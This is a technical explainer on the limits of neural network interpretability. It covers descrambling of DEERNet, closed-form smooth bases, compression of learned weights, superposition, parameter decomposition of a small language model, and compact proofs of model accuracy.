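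Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their central assumption fails in language models. A basis can't have more directions than the layer has coordinates, but a language model may represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If so, no rotation of the hidden coordinates could give every feature its own axis.

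## Can a scrambled layer be made readable by choosing the smoothest basis?

To descramble a layer, researchers choose a criterion for readable activations, then search for the rotation of the hidden basis that best meets it. Amey and colleagues chose smoothness and used it to interpret a small network that processes physics measurements. In the smooth basis, they recognised several standard signal-processing operations. Later theoretical work gave an exact formula for this basis, which implies that some of these patterns would appear whatever the network had learned.

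### Searching for a smooth basis

The network takes in a signal as a list of values in time order and outputs another ordered list. The hidden units have no such order, because the starting weights are random and training doesn't require one. This is why Amey and colleagues call the matrices scrambled. To look for a better basis, they insert a matrix P and its inverse before the nonlinearity f:

W₂ f(W₁x) = W₂ f(P⁻¹ P W₁x).

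They then read PW₁ instead of W₁, restricting P to rotations without reflections. Applying such a rotation loses no information, and these rotations form a continuous family that gradient methods can search. They also note that many physical signals have equivalent descriptions that differ by a rotation.

This network applies a tanh after W₁, so the next matrix can't absorb P⁻¹ for a general rotation P. PW₁ therefore lets us view the signals entering the tanh in a different basis, but it can't serve as the first matrix of an equivalent network.

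Amey and colleagues measure roughness with the second derivative. In its simplest form, for a list v arranged in a ring, this replaces each entry vⱼ with vⱼ₋₁ − 2vⱼ + vⱼ₊₁. A constant list becomes zero, while the zigzag (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes four times as large. Let D be the matrix that performs this operation (they use a more accurate version based on Fourier transforms), and let the columns of X be the training inputs. They choose the P that minimises

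‖D P W₁ X‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Without the restriction to rotations, the best choice would be P = 0.

The objective measures how smooth the signals leaving the matrix are, not how smooth the matrix itself is. This is a weaker requirement, since a matrix with jagged columns can still turn typical inputs into smooth signals.

To keep P a rotation during the search, they use the Cayley transform,

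P = (I − Q)(I + Q)⁻¹,

where Q is antisymmetric, meaning that its transpose is −Q. For example, the Q with rows (0, 1/3) and (−1/3, 0) gives the rotation by about 37 degrees from the three-matrix example. For 80 hidden coordinates, Q has 3,160 independent entries, which an ordinary optimiser can adjust freely.

### A network that measures distances in molecules

The test case was DEERNet, which Worswick, Spencer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep neural network processing of DEER data*, designed for an experiment called double electron–electron resonance (DEER). In this experiment, researchers typically attach two magnetic tags to a molecule and record a signal that oscillates at a frequency proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance between the tags. Halving the distance makes the oscillation eight times faster. Because a sample contains many distances, the recorded trace is

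Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr,

where p(r) is the distribution of distances and the kernel γ(r, t) is the trace that a single distance would produce. Recovering p from Γ is hard because a tiny change in the trace can cause a large change in the answer. The standard method deals with this by favouring answers with a small second derivative. DEERNet instead learns the conversion from simulated traces with added noise and a slowly decaying baseline.

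The version that Amey and colleagues analyse in most detail has two weight matrices, with 256 time points at the input and 256 distances at the output. In the original tests, a network of this depth had a mean relative error of 9.0%, compared with 6.9% for networks with five or six layers. Amey and colleagues could reduce the hidden layer to 80 coordinates after removing singular components with insignificant gains.

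The first matrix looked like noise before descrambling and like a pattern of interlocking waves afterwards. A Fourier transform of both its sides suggested three operations:

- a low-pass filter, which removes fast noise;
- a notch filter at zero frequency, which removes the baseline;
- a conversion of the frequency scale from cubic to linear, which roughly takes the cube root of each frequency.

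The third operation makes physical sense, because the cube root of the DEER frequency is proportional to 1/r.

The second matrix converted fast oscillations into short distances and slow ones into long distances. After descrambling, the input directions of its singular value decomposition looked like slightly distorted sine waves, and the output directions looked like distorted Chebyshev polynomials. Chebyshev polynomials are a standard sequence of curves, beginning 1, x, 2x² − 1 and 4x³ − 3x, each of which crosses zero once more than the one before. The matrix used fewer of these polynomials than a grid of 256 points can represent, which limits how jagged the answer can be. Amey and colleagues think this is how the network handles the problem's instability.

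### A formula for the smoothest basis

Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, show that the search is unnecessary because the minimum has an exact formula. Write Z = W₁X for the hidden signals. Their principal components, calculated here without subtracting the mean, are the columns of U in

Z Zᵀ = U Λ Uᵀ,

where the diagonal of Λ lists their strengths λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … in decreasing order. The same decomposition of the roughness measure is

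DᵀD = T Ω Tᵀ,

where the columns of T are waves and the diagonal of Ω lists their roughness ω₁ ≤ ω₂ ≤ … in increasing order. The first column of T is a constant, the next two are the slowest sine and cosine, and the last are the fastest. The smoothest basis is then

P = T Uᵀ.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Define R = TᵀPU. This is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and choosing P is equivalent to choosing R.
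2. Substituting both decompositions into the objective turns it into Σ ωᵢ λⱼ Rᵢⱼ², summed over all i and j. The squared entries in each row and each column of R add up to 1, so the objective is an average of the costs of pairing the principal components one-to-one with waves. It can't be lower than the cost of the best such pairing.
3. The best pairing matches the strongest component with the smoothest wave, the second strongest with the second smoothest, and so on. With strengths 9 and 1 and roughness 1 and 16, for example, this costs 9 × 1 + 1 × 16 = 25, while the opposite pairing costs 145. Choosing R = I gives the best pairing, so P = TUᵀ.

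If this P includes a reflection, flipping the sign of one wave removes it without any loss of smoothness. The optimisation therefore reduces to a singular value decomposition of the hidden signals, followed by a relabelling. The waves in T depend only on the number of hidden units and the choice of D. The data and the trained weights affect P only through U.

### Waves that appear whatever the network learned

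Suppose the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally and independently in every direction. The principal components of the hidden signals are then the output directions of W₁ itself. If W₁ = U S Vᵀ, with gains that all differ, the descrambled matrix is

P W₁ = T Uᵀ U S Vᵀ = T S Vᵀ.

Descrambling replaces the matrix's own output directions with waves, so the gains and input directions are the only parts of the result that training could have affected.

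A four-unit layer that only rescales its inputs shows how misleading this can be. For isotropic inputs and the simple ring version of D, descrambling changes the matrix as follows:

```
| 4  0  0  0 |        | 2   2.12   0      0.5 |
| 0  3  0  0 |        | 2   0      1.41  -0.5 |
| 0  0  2  0 |   →    | 2  -2.12   0      0.5 |
| 0  0  0  1 |        | 2   0     -1.41  -0.5 |
```

The roughness falls from 180 to 68, the lowest value any rotation can reach. The new matrix writes a constant, a cosine, a sine and a zigzag, although the original did not use waves. A noise matrix with the same gains would give the same waves.

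We also can't tell from the amount of smoothing whether the hidden signals had a natural order. If all four gains were equal, every rotation would give the same roughness. Descrambling can make signals smoother only when some directions are stronger than others, so a smoother result is mainly evidence that a few directions dominate.

Descrambling can hide an order that was already there. Suppose the hidden units form a ring and the layer computes the second difference of its input, which amplifies a zigzag most and removes a constant. Descrambling pairs the strongest output with the smoothest wave, so the new matrix appears to turn a zigzag into a constant. Sule and colleagues claim that descrambling only reorders the units in convolutional layers with isotropic inputs, but their proof assumes that TΠᵀTᵀ equals Πᵀ for a reordering Π, which is not true in general.

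#### Real inputs can add structure of their own

Real DEER traces are far from isotropic. Sule and colleagues show that the isotropic formula holds approximately when noise dominates the signal, but the noise in DEERNet's training data was at most about a tenth of the depth of the oscillation. For such inputs, the descrambled matrix is TUᵀW₁, and U depends on the data as well as the weights. The hidden signals still become waves, because the formula pairs their principal components with the columns of T for any inputs.

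This dependence on the data creates a further problem. Suppose W₁ is an untrained random rotation, and let U_X hold the principal components of the inputs. The hidden signals then have principal components W₁U_X, so

P W₁ = T (W₁U_X)ᵀ W₁ = T U_Xᵀ.

The descrambled matrix now has meaningful input directions, but they come entirely from the data. DEER traces are combinations of the physics kernel, so we expect their principal components to reflect the inverse-cube law. Descrambling an untrained layer on these traces could therefore reveal signs of real physics that the layer never learned. An ordinary random starting matrix isn't exactly a rotation, but it should give a similar, noisier result.

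The obvious control is to descramble DEERNet before training and compare the result, which neither paper reports.

### Which DEERNet findings survive

The low-pass and notch filters don't depend on descrambling if they only describe which input frequencies pass through the first layer. The descrambling rotation P preserves lengths, so ‖PW₁x‖ = ‖W₁x‖ for every input x. We can therefore feed in one wave at a time and measure the size of W₁x. An untrained random matrix would respond about equally to all frequencies, so a strong preference for some of them is evidence of learning.

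Sule and colleagues measured how much of the first matrix's norm lay at output frequencies above 10. The share was 79% for the original matrix and 1.0% when they used the exact formula. The frequencies up to 10 correspond to 21 waves (a constant, plus a sine and a cosine for each frequency), which the formula assigns to the 21 strongest hidden directions. The 1.0% figure therefore shows that the first layer writes almost entirely in those directions, but not that it produces slow signals.

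The criterion also partly produces the cubic conversion. In the descrambled matrix, a component's output frequency depends mainly on its rank by strength. A cubic curve linking input and output frequencies would then mean that a component's input frequency rises with roughly the cube of its rank. This could still be a fact about the network, but only if it can be found in the trained weights without using the data.

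Sule and colleagues provide evidence that they do. They took the input directions of the original trained W₁, scaled by their gains, and compared their Fourier transform with that of the kernel's singular vectors. Both contained curved streaks with the cubic shape, though the network's were noisier. This comparison doesn't use P, so the problem with untrained layers doesn't apply. The result also agrees with a simplified theory of training, in which a linear network learns to take its input along the kernel's output directions. We think this is the best evidence that the first layer learned something about the physics, although the comparison was made by eye.

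#### The second layer's sine waves and polynomials

For the second matrix, Amey and colleagues inserted the rotation after the tanh and jointly minimised the roughness of the hidden signals and the roughness of the matrix along its hidden dimension. Minimising the second term alone would set P to TV₂ᵀ, by the same proof as before, and so turn the input directions V₂ of any matrix into exact waves. Their objective therefore favours the sine waves they found. They attribute the slight distortions to imperfect training, but a compromise between the two terms could also cause them.

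The polynomials are on the other side of the matrix, where the outputs have a natural order. Writing W₂ = U₂S₂V₂ᵀ gives

W₂P⁻¹ = U₂ S₂ (P V₂)ᵀ,

so the output directions U₂ are the same before and after descrambling. Amey and colleagues say that singular vectors are informative here only after descrambling, but that is true only of the input side of this matrix. Sule and colleagues likewise recovered a similar set of curves without optimising anything, from the principal components of the second layer's outputs. Each curve overlapped with several neighbouring Chebyshev polynomials, so the match to that particular family is loose.

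The training data could also explain why the outputs look like polynomials. Each training answer was a distance distribution with a few smooth peaks at random positions. If we place copies of one bump at random positions around a ring, the principal components of the resulting lists of values are exactly waves, whatever the shape of the bump. On an interval, we would expect similar oscillating curves. Any network that reproduces such answers will have outputs that vary along curves like these. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) similarly warns that, in neuroscience data, methods such as PCA optimise particular statistics, so the patterns they produce can look intuitive and still mislead.

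| Finding | Does it depend on P? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| First layer blocks the baseline and fast noise | No | A learned preference among input frequencies |
| First layer writes waves | Yes | Nothing about learning |
| Cubic frequency curve | Partly | Learned physics, if the original input directions also show it |
| Second layer reads sine waves | Yes | Nothing about learning |
| Second layer writes polynomial-like curves | No | That training shaped the outputs, possibly just to match smooth answers |

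### Does the replica confirm the interpretation?

Amey and colleagues tested their interpretation by building a replacement for DEERNet from standard components. A notch filter removes the baseline and a low-pass filter removes the noise. A single matrix then performs both the frequency conversion and the change from time to distance. They calculated it as

M = A Bᵀ (B Bᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where the columns of A are example distance distributions, the columns of B are the traces that physics predicts for them, and λ limits how strongly the matrix amplifies small errors.

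In their published example, the replica's answer agreed reasonably well with the known distribution. They report that the replica performed similarly to the network on a large set of other traces, although they occasionally had to adjust the filters' frequency limits. They don't give an average error for the replica.

The replica's success shows that these operations are enough to solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence that DEERNet uses them. The matrix M comes from the known physics, not from the network's weights. It is a conventional regularised solution to the DEER equation, so we would expect it to work even if the network used another method. A more direct test would replace one trained layer at a time, or check whether the replica and the network make the same mistakes on the same traces.

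Amey and colleagues examined 100 DEERNets trained from different starting weights and found the same interpretation in each. The networks differed only in small details that the smoothness criterion leaves open, such as circular shifts of the hidden dimension, signs and the phases of waves. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency are equally smooth, so rotating between them doesn't change the smoothness. The networks would have agreed on waves anyway under this criterion, but agreement on which input frequencies the first layer blocks would be informative.

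Because the minimum isn't unique, different search methods can return different rotations. Sule and colleagues tried three versions of gradient descent and the exact formula on the first layer. The rotations looked quite different, but the descrambled matrices looked much alike. Gradient descent left 5% to 8% of the norm above output frequency 10, while the formula left 1.0%. Sule and colleagues suggest that the formula may therefore give clearer explanations, but the lower percentage only shows that it satisfies the smoothness criterion more exactly.

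### A third layer and a different criterion

A descrambled pattern is easy to overinterpret, as a deeper DEERNet shows. In a version with three weight matrices, Amey and colleagues found that the middle matrix reversed the phases of some waves and left others alone. Their proposed explanation is that gradient descent can't cross between rotations and reflections, because no continuous path connects them. If the random start puts the network on the wrong side, the middle layer learns to supply the missing reflection. To test this, they checked the middle matrix's determinant, which would be negative if the matrix included a reflection, and it was.

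This test can't support the explanation, because swapping two hidden units and adjusting the next matrix to match changes the sign of the determinant without changing the network's output. Every such network therefore has an equivalent copy whose middle matrix has a positive determinant.

Smoothness is also the wrong criterion for many networks. Amey and colleagues analysed another network that removes noise from voice recordings. It receives eight time slices of 129 frequencies each, or 1,032 inputs in total, and there is no reason to expect its hidden signals to be smooth. So they chose the rotation that put as much of the first matrix's squared weight as possible on its diagonal, so that each hidden coordinate corresponded to one input.

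About half of the matrix's norm ended up on the main diagonal. This is weak evidence of structure, because the best rotation would put at least 72% of the squared norm of a large square noise matrix there. (The trained matrix may score lower because its gains are less equal.) Better evidence is that much of the remaining weight lay on other diagonals, which link the same hidden coordinate to different time slices. The criterion doesn't reward weight on these diagonals, and a noise matrix wouldn't concentrate weight there.

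Amey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a criterion takes creativity and that they needed a lot of specialist knowledge to recognise the results. They recommend first finding out what each layer does by other methods, then descrambling it to see the details. They limit their claims to small networks, since larger ones might learn different strategies each time they are trained. Sule and colleagues add that the method can miss nonlinear operations and patterns that extend across several layers.

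Descrambling does not appear to have a published follow-up from 2025 or 2026, but researchers have found a similar problem in sparse autoencoders, a much more widely used method. These are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Researchers often judge them by asking a language model to describe each feature, then testing how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights.

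For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the test does not give high scores to everything. Random layers seem to preserve enough of the structure of text for the autoencoder to find describable features.

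Heap and colleagues could tell the trained models from the random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

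## When does decomposing the weights fail to show the algorithm?

Descrambling can produce patterns in a layer that never learned them. A decomposition can also miss an algorithm that the network does compute. When a decomposition shows no algorithm, the method may have failed, or the network may have no short algorithm to find.

### Compressing a network that does three sums

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, claims that no decomposition of a trained network's final weights alone can find the correlations that encode its algorithm. The evidence comes from small transformers that learned to compute x + y, xy and x² + y² at once, all modulo 97. The tasks share the transformer's middle layers, which Xu calls the trunk, but each has its own readout. Xu trained models of three sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, at five strengths of weight decay. In all 15 conditions,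 average accuracy on new pairs of numbers was above 97%.

Xu then tested how far the learned change in the weights could be compressed. He subtracted the trunk's starting weights from its trained weights, compressed the difference, added the result back to the starting weights and measured accuracy. The embeddings and readouts kept their trained values. He tried three kinds of compression:

- Keep the 64 strongest singular components of each matrix's change. This is half of the full rank in the two smaller models and a quarter in the largest.
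- Write out each matrix's change as one long list, stack the 12 or 24 lists as the rows of a table, and keep half of the table's singular components.
- Treat all the weights at each saved point in training as one long vector, and keep the few directions along which this vector moved most.

| Compression | Accuracy across the 15 conditions |
|---|---|
| 64 components per matrix | 3% to 87% |
| Half of the joint components | 1% to 11% |
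| Three directions of the training path | 57% to 99% |
| Five directions of the training path | 93% to 99% |

Stronger weight decay made the first method much less accurate. Its accuracy was 67% to 87% at the weakest setting and 3% to 8% at the strongest, compared with about 1% for guessing.

Xu concludes that the algorithm lies in coordinated changes across all the matrices, and that these changes are visible only in the training path. Xu calls this "holographic encoding".

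### Why the compression fails

A matrix's change during training can have high rank even if the trained matrix has low rank. Suppose a matrix starts as diag(0, 1) and ends as diag(3, 0). The trained matrix has rank one, but the change is diag(3, −1), which has rank two. The best rank-one approximation of the change is diag(3, 0), and adding it to the starting matrix gives diag(3, 1), which restores the 1 that training had removed.

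Something similar probably happened in these networks, because weight decay had erased most of the starting noise. The largest model with the strongest decay learned all three tasks by step 6,400. By then, decay alone would have shrunk the starting values to about 0.2% of their size. In the smallest model, which trained for longer, they would have shrunk far more. The change in the weights therefore contains nearly all of the starting noise with its sign reversed. A rank-64 approximation of the change cancels only part of this noise, and the rest stays in the rebuilt network.

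The singular values fit this explanation. On average, 44% to 52% of a matrix's components accounted for 90% of the squared size of its change, and 77% to 80% accounted for 99%. For a square matrix of pure noise, the figures would be about 51% and 77%. (Some trunk matrices aren't square, so the comparison is approximate.)

The same explanation could account for the effect of weight decay. Stronger decay usually leaves smaller trained weights, so the same amount of leftover noise does more harm. Xu suggests instead that stronger decay makes the network depend more on its weaker components. Truncating the trained weights themselves would help distinguish the two explanations, but Xu does not report that test. Yunis and colleagues did examine trained weights, and found that the matrices of a modular-addition transformer became low-rank as it learned to answer new sums.

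Even a successful version of this test would measure how compressible a matrix is, and a matrix can be incompressible but easy to understand. The randomly rotated identity matrix from earlier has 512 equal gains, so no small set of components can replace it, but in the right pair of bases it only copies its input.

#### Stacking matrices does not connect them

Joint decomposition is meant to find structure shared between matrices, but it compares them entry by entry. It doesn't compute the overlap matrix, which shows matches between layers by multiplying one layer's output directions by the next layer's input directions.

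The result therefore depends on the arbitrary hidden basis. If two neighbouring linear layers are both diag(2, 1), their product is diag(4, 1) and their lists of entries are identical, with a cosine of 1. Rotating the hidden basis by 90 degrees gives

```
W₁ = | 0  -1 |    W₂ = |  0  2 |    W₂W₁ = | 4  0 |
     | 2   0 |         | -1  0 |           | 0  1 |
```

The product is the same, but the cosine between the two lists is now −0.8. Because the cosine can change this much while the computation stays the same, we can't use it to determine whether the layers work together.

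Near-chance accuracy at half rank is also unsurprising. Long lists of unrelated numbers are almost perpendicular when treated as vectors, so they share little structure that a joint decomposition could use. If the vectors have similar magnitudes, keeping half of the components discards roughly half of the total squared change.

#### The training path nearly contains the answer

Describing the trained weights with five directions takes five times as much space as storing the weights, because each direction has as many entries as the set of weights it describes.

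The leading direction also points largely towards the trained weights. Xu measures every checkpoint from the starting point, and the first direction explains 90% to 97% of the variance along the path. Even if we kept only the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones, we could rebuild any network perfectly, whether it had learned an algorithm, memorised a table or learned nothing useful. If a few path directions are enough to rebuild a network, we know that training stayed close to those directions, but not where the algorithm is.

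#### Separating the tasks without the path

Another of Xu's experiments weakens his conclusion. For each task, he found the ten directions in weight space along which the gradient of that task's loss varied most, and removed the trained weights' component along them. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points but changed accuracy on the other two tasks by no more than about one point. The directions for different tasks were also nearly perpendicular, with average overlaps of 0.06 to 0.12.

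Xu removed directions in weight space that can be found using only the trained network and some data. At least one analysis of the finished network can therefore separate the tasks, although Xu describes the separation as one between activations that is invisible in the weights. The analysis doesn't show how the network computes each answer, and some selectivity is expected because Xu chose the directions each task is most sensitive to.

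The study shows that the share of squared change kept in a matrix is a poor guide to whether the network still works. In the two smaller models, 64 components kept about 90% of the squared change in a typical matrix, yet accuracy could fall to 3%. This is a good reason not to compress the learned change in such networks one matrix at a time. It has not been tested whether multiplying or realigning their trained matrices would make them readable.

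### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has coordinates, so the features' directions overlap. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others. This interference is tolerable if few features are active at once and a nonlinearity can remove small errors.

Singular vectors are always perpendicular, so they can't match overlapping features one for one. Suppose three features share a plane and point 120 degrees apart:

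(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

A matrix reads each feature into its own output, the first with a gain of 2 and the others with a gain of 1, and a ReLU follows:

```
W = |  2     0    |
    | -0.5   0.87 |
    | -0.5  -0.87 |
```

The natural description of the matrix has three pieces, one per row, but the singular value decomposition has only two components because the matrix has two columns. One component reads (1, 0) and writes to all three outputs. The other reads (0, 1) and writes to the second and third outputs with opposite signs. Neither component corresponds to the second or third feature.

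The table shows what happens when only the second feature is active.

| Pieces kept | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | (−1, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Second row only | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| First singular component only | (−1, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Second singular component only | (0, 0.75, −0.75) | (0, 0.75, 0) |

The second row is enough by itself, because the ReLU removes the interference from the other two. Both singular components are needed for the right answer, even though the network is using only one feature. Rotating the two singular directions would not help, because any two perpendicular directions in the plane miss at least one of the features.

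### Finding the pieces that each input needs

Parameter decomposition splits weight matrices into pieces like the rows in this example. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and each input should need only a few of them.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) traces three versions of the method. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, split a network into pieces that could each span every matrix at full rank. Each piece takes as much memory as the whole network, which makes the method impractical for large models. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, used rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested them by removing random amounts of the ones that seemed unnecessary. The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Bushnaq,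 Braun and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and were the first to apply such a method to a complete language model.

#### The objective

The Goodfire method writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. This resembles a singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

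For every word in a text, a second network estimates each piece's causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply the piece by a factor that can lie anywhere from g to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be wholly or partly removed. They train the pieces and the second network together to meet several conditions:

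- The model's output should stay close to the original when the factors are random, and also when a search picks the factors that do the most damage.
- The importance values should be as small as possible.
- No piece should be important more often than necessary.
- Δ should be small.

The search for damaging factors accounts for pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose two pieces add +1 and −1 to the same output. A method that always removed all the unimportant pieces together could wrongly ignore both, because removing them together leaves the output unchanged. The Goodfire method has to count both as important, because removing only one changes the output.

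Two unrelated computations can sometimes share one rank-one piece, for example if one uses positive values along the piece's input direction and the other uses negative values. The penalty on frequent use encourages the method to give each computation its own piece.

In the three-feature example, the three rows would meet these conditions. When one feature is active, removing the other two rows, partly or entirely, doesn't change the output.

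#### What it found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces across its 24 weight matrices, but the method used only 9,972, of which an average of 205 were important for any one word. A singular value decomposition of the same matrices would give up to 18,432 components.

Many pieces had a recognisable role. One piece of a key matrix responded to the word "it", and one piece of a query matrix responded to forms of "to be". Another query piece and key piece in the same layer were active on nearly every word, and together they made several attention heads attend to recent words. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention. Decomposing each head separately would have split this mechanism into several parts.

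Because the model uses rotary position embedding, the researchers calculated the interaction between each query piece and each key piece separately for every distance between two words.

The pieces together accounted for most of what the matrices do, but the small set chosen for each word left more out.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original model had this loss |
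|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial removal of unimportant pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The difference between 2.71 and 2.94 matters because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training. The description that uses only important pieces therefore misses much of what the model learned later. An eighth is still better than one published result for sparse autoencoders, where replacing a single layer of GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute, but the models are too different for a fair comparison.

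The decomposition also fails under an extended search for damaging factors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Some pieces that the method marks as unimportant can therefore change the output greatly in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but it is unclear how much robustness is enough to call the pieces the model's real mechanisms.

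They also compared their method with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using a few features at a time. With each method's usual training objective, parameter decomposition preserved more of the model's performance for a given number of active pieces, but this advantage disappeared when they matched the objectives. The methods differed more clearly when more pieces were available. Transcoders used nearly all the extra features, while parameter decomposition kept using about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, even with eight times as many available as in the smallest run. This suggests that the number of pieces used is a property of the model and not just of the settings.

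#### Do repeated runs find the same pieces?

If the pieces are the network's real parts, a second run of the method should find them again. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the best-matching pieces from two complete decompositions of this model, started from different random seeds, had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions. The best match among several hundred random directions of this width would be around 0.1, so the runs agree far more than chance. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is hard to reconcile with a unique set of parts.

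Agreement was much better with a narrower method that decomposes only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in Δ. In one test, the inputs were two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Decomposing for both lines together produced 77 pieces, and 69 of them were close matches for pieces found by decomposing for each line separately.

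They then applied the method to a 12-layer model and edited two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to numpy and one to pandas. Within each pair, they swapped the output directions and adjusted their strengths. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions hardly changed on most other text. This is strong evidence that these pieces carry the two associations, since the training objective never rewarded swapping. But each association is a short memorised sequence, which makes this an easy case, and they tried the swap on only these two pairs.

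Redundancy is a further problem for both methods. If a network has two mechanisms that each produce the same answer, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged. A decomposition that keeps as few pieces as possible may therefore describe only one of them. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that this is still unresolved for complete decompositions and may be worse for narrow ones.

### When small leftovers multiply

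A decomposition can reveal the right algorithm and still leave a remainder that is hard to dismiss. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* when they tried to turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical guarantee.

One study trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head, no feedforward layer and 32 hidden coordinates. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

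The head's algorithm is to attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever it attends to. Multiplying the query-side embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the key-side embeddings together gives a single 64 by 64 table of attention scores. In the main example, the table's largest gain was about 7,440 and the next was just under 15, so one singular component describes the table almost completely. That component increases steadily with the number being attended to. On average, the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it.

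#### What the guarantees cost

The goal was to prove a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs without running the model on each one. Understanding the model better allows a shorter calculation, but the proof must assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
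| Treat the attention pattern, the copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Replace the attention pattern with a low-rank approximation, and partly multiply out the leftovers | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, without multiplying the leftovers | 2 million | 31.6% |

The guarantee falls from 95.3% to 31.6%, although the models and their true accuracy are the same in every row. It falls because the shorter proofs can rule out less, so the drop doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. A more accurate explanation does help, since models whose attention tables were closer to rank one tended to have better guarantees from the same type of proof.

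#### Why the worst case is so bad

In the attention calculation, removing the strongest components from each of the four matrices left remainders that looked like noise. The product of these four remainders is the part of the attention table that the low-rank description misses. Its importance depends on how much it could change the head's preference between two numbers, which is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product.

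In the example model, the true value is about 1.85. The bound on it depends on how much of the product the proof computes.

| Calculation | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and read off the answer | 1.85 |
| Multiply all four and use only the largest gain of the result | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four matrices' largest gains together | 43 |
| Multiply their Frobenius norms together | 2,732 |

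The third row shows how the problem arises. The largest gains are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and their product is about 30. Applying the matrix to a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere gives the difference between two entries. That vector has length √2, so the bound on the difference is √2 times the product, or about 43.

Multiplying the gains assumes that each matrix's strongest output lies exactly in the direction the next matrix amplifies most. This is very unlikely for matrices that look like noise, but the proof can rule it out only by calculating how the directions overlap, which takes most of the computation needed to multiply the matrices.

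On the same scale, increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7, so a leftover of 1.85 can't make the head score a smaller number above a larger one. A bound of 43 doesn't rule this out, even for numbers six apart.

Gross and colleagues found a calculation that takes less compute and gives a tighter bound than the largest gain of the full product. It bounds how much each row of one matrix can vary and combines this with the sizes of the entries in the other. The resulting bound was 7.94, or 5.67 after removing the two strongest components from all four matrices. When they applied the same idea repeatedly, so that the proof multiplied no large matrices, the bound rose to 97.

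The difficulty is likely to grow with depth, since each further matrix adds another factor to the worst case. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't build up, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. The problem is less serious for ordinary interpretability, because researchers can run the model and measure the leftovers directly. It matters when someone needs assurance about untested inputs.

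### Does a clean algorithm have to be there?

The methods above can only find a clean algorithm if the weights they examine contain one. The frozen middle layers of the random transformers described earlier did not contain one. A network that starts out implementing a known algorithm may also stop implementing it during training.

Engineers can design a network so that its layers match the steps of a known algorithm, but the trained weights don't necessarily carry out those steps. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) calls this the algorithmic alignment gap. Because of this gap, the design shows what kind of calculation the network could do, but not which one it learned.

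They tested this with image classifiers that started as exact copies of the wavelet scattering transform. This algorithm applies short wave-like filters to an image, takes the size of each response and averages over space. They then trained the filters on texture photographs, sometimes with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. For comparison, they trained the same design from random weights.

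The table gives test accuracy on one set of texture photographs, using all the training data.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original algorithm with a trained readout | 35.4% |
| Started from the algorithm, strong penalty on movement | 40.8% |
| Started from the algorithm, no penalty | 43.3% |
| Started from random weights | 34.1% |

The algorithm was a useful starting point, but the network did best when it was free to depart from that algorithm, so the original algorithm doesn't fully explain the trained network's accuracy.

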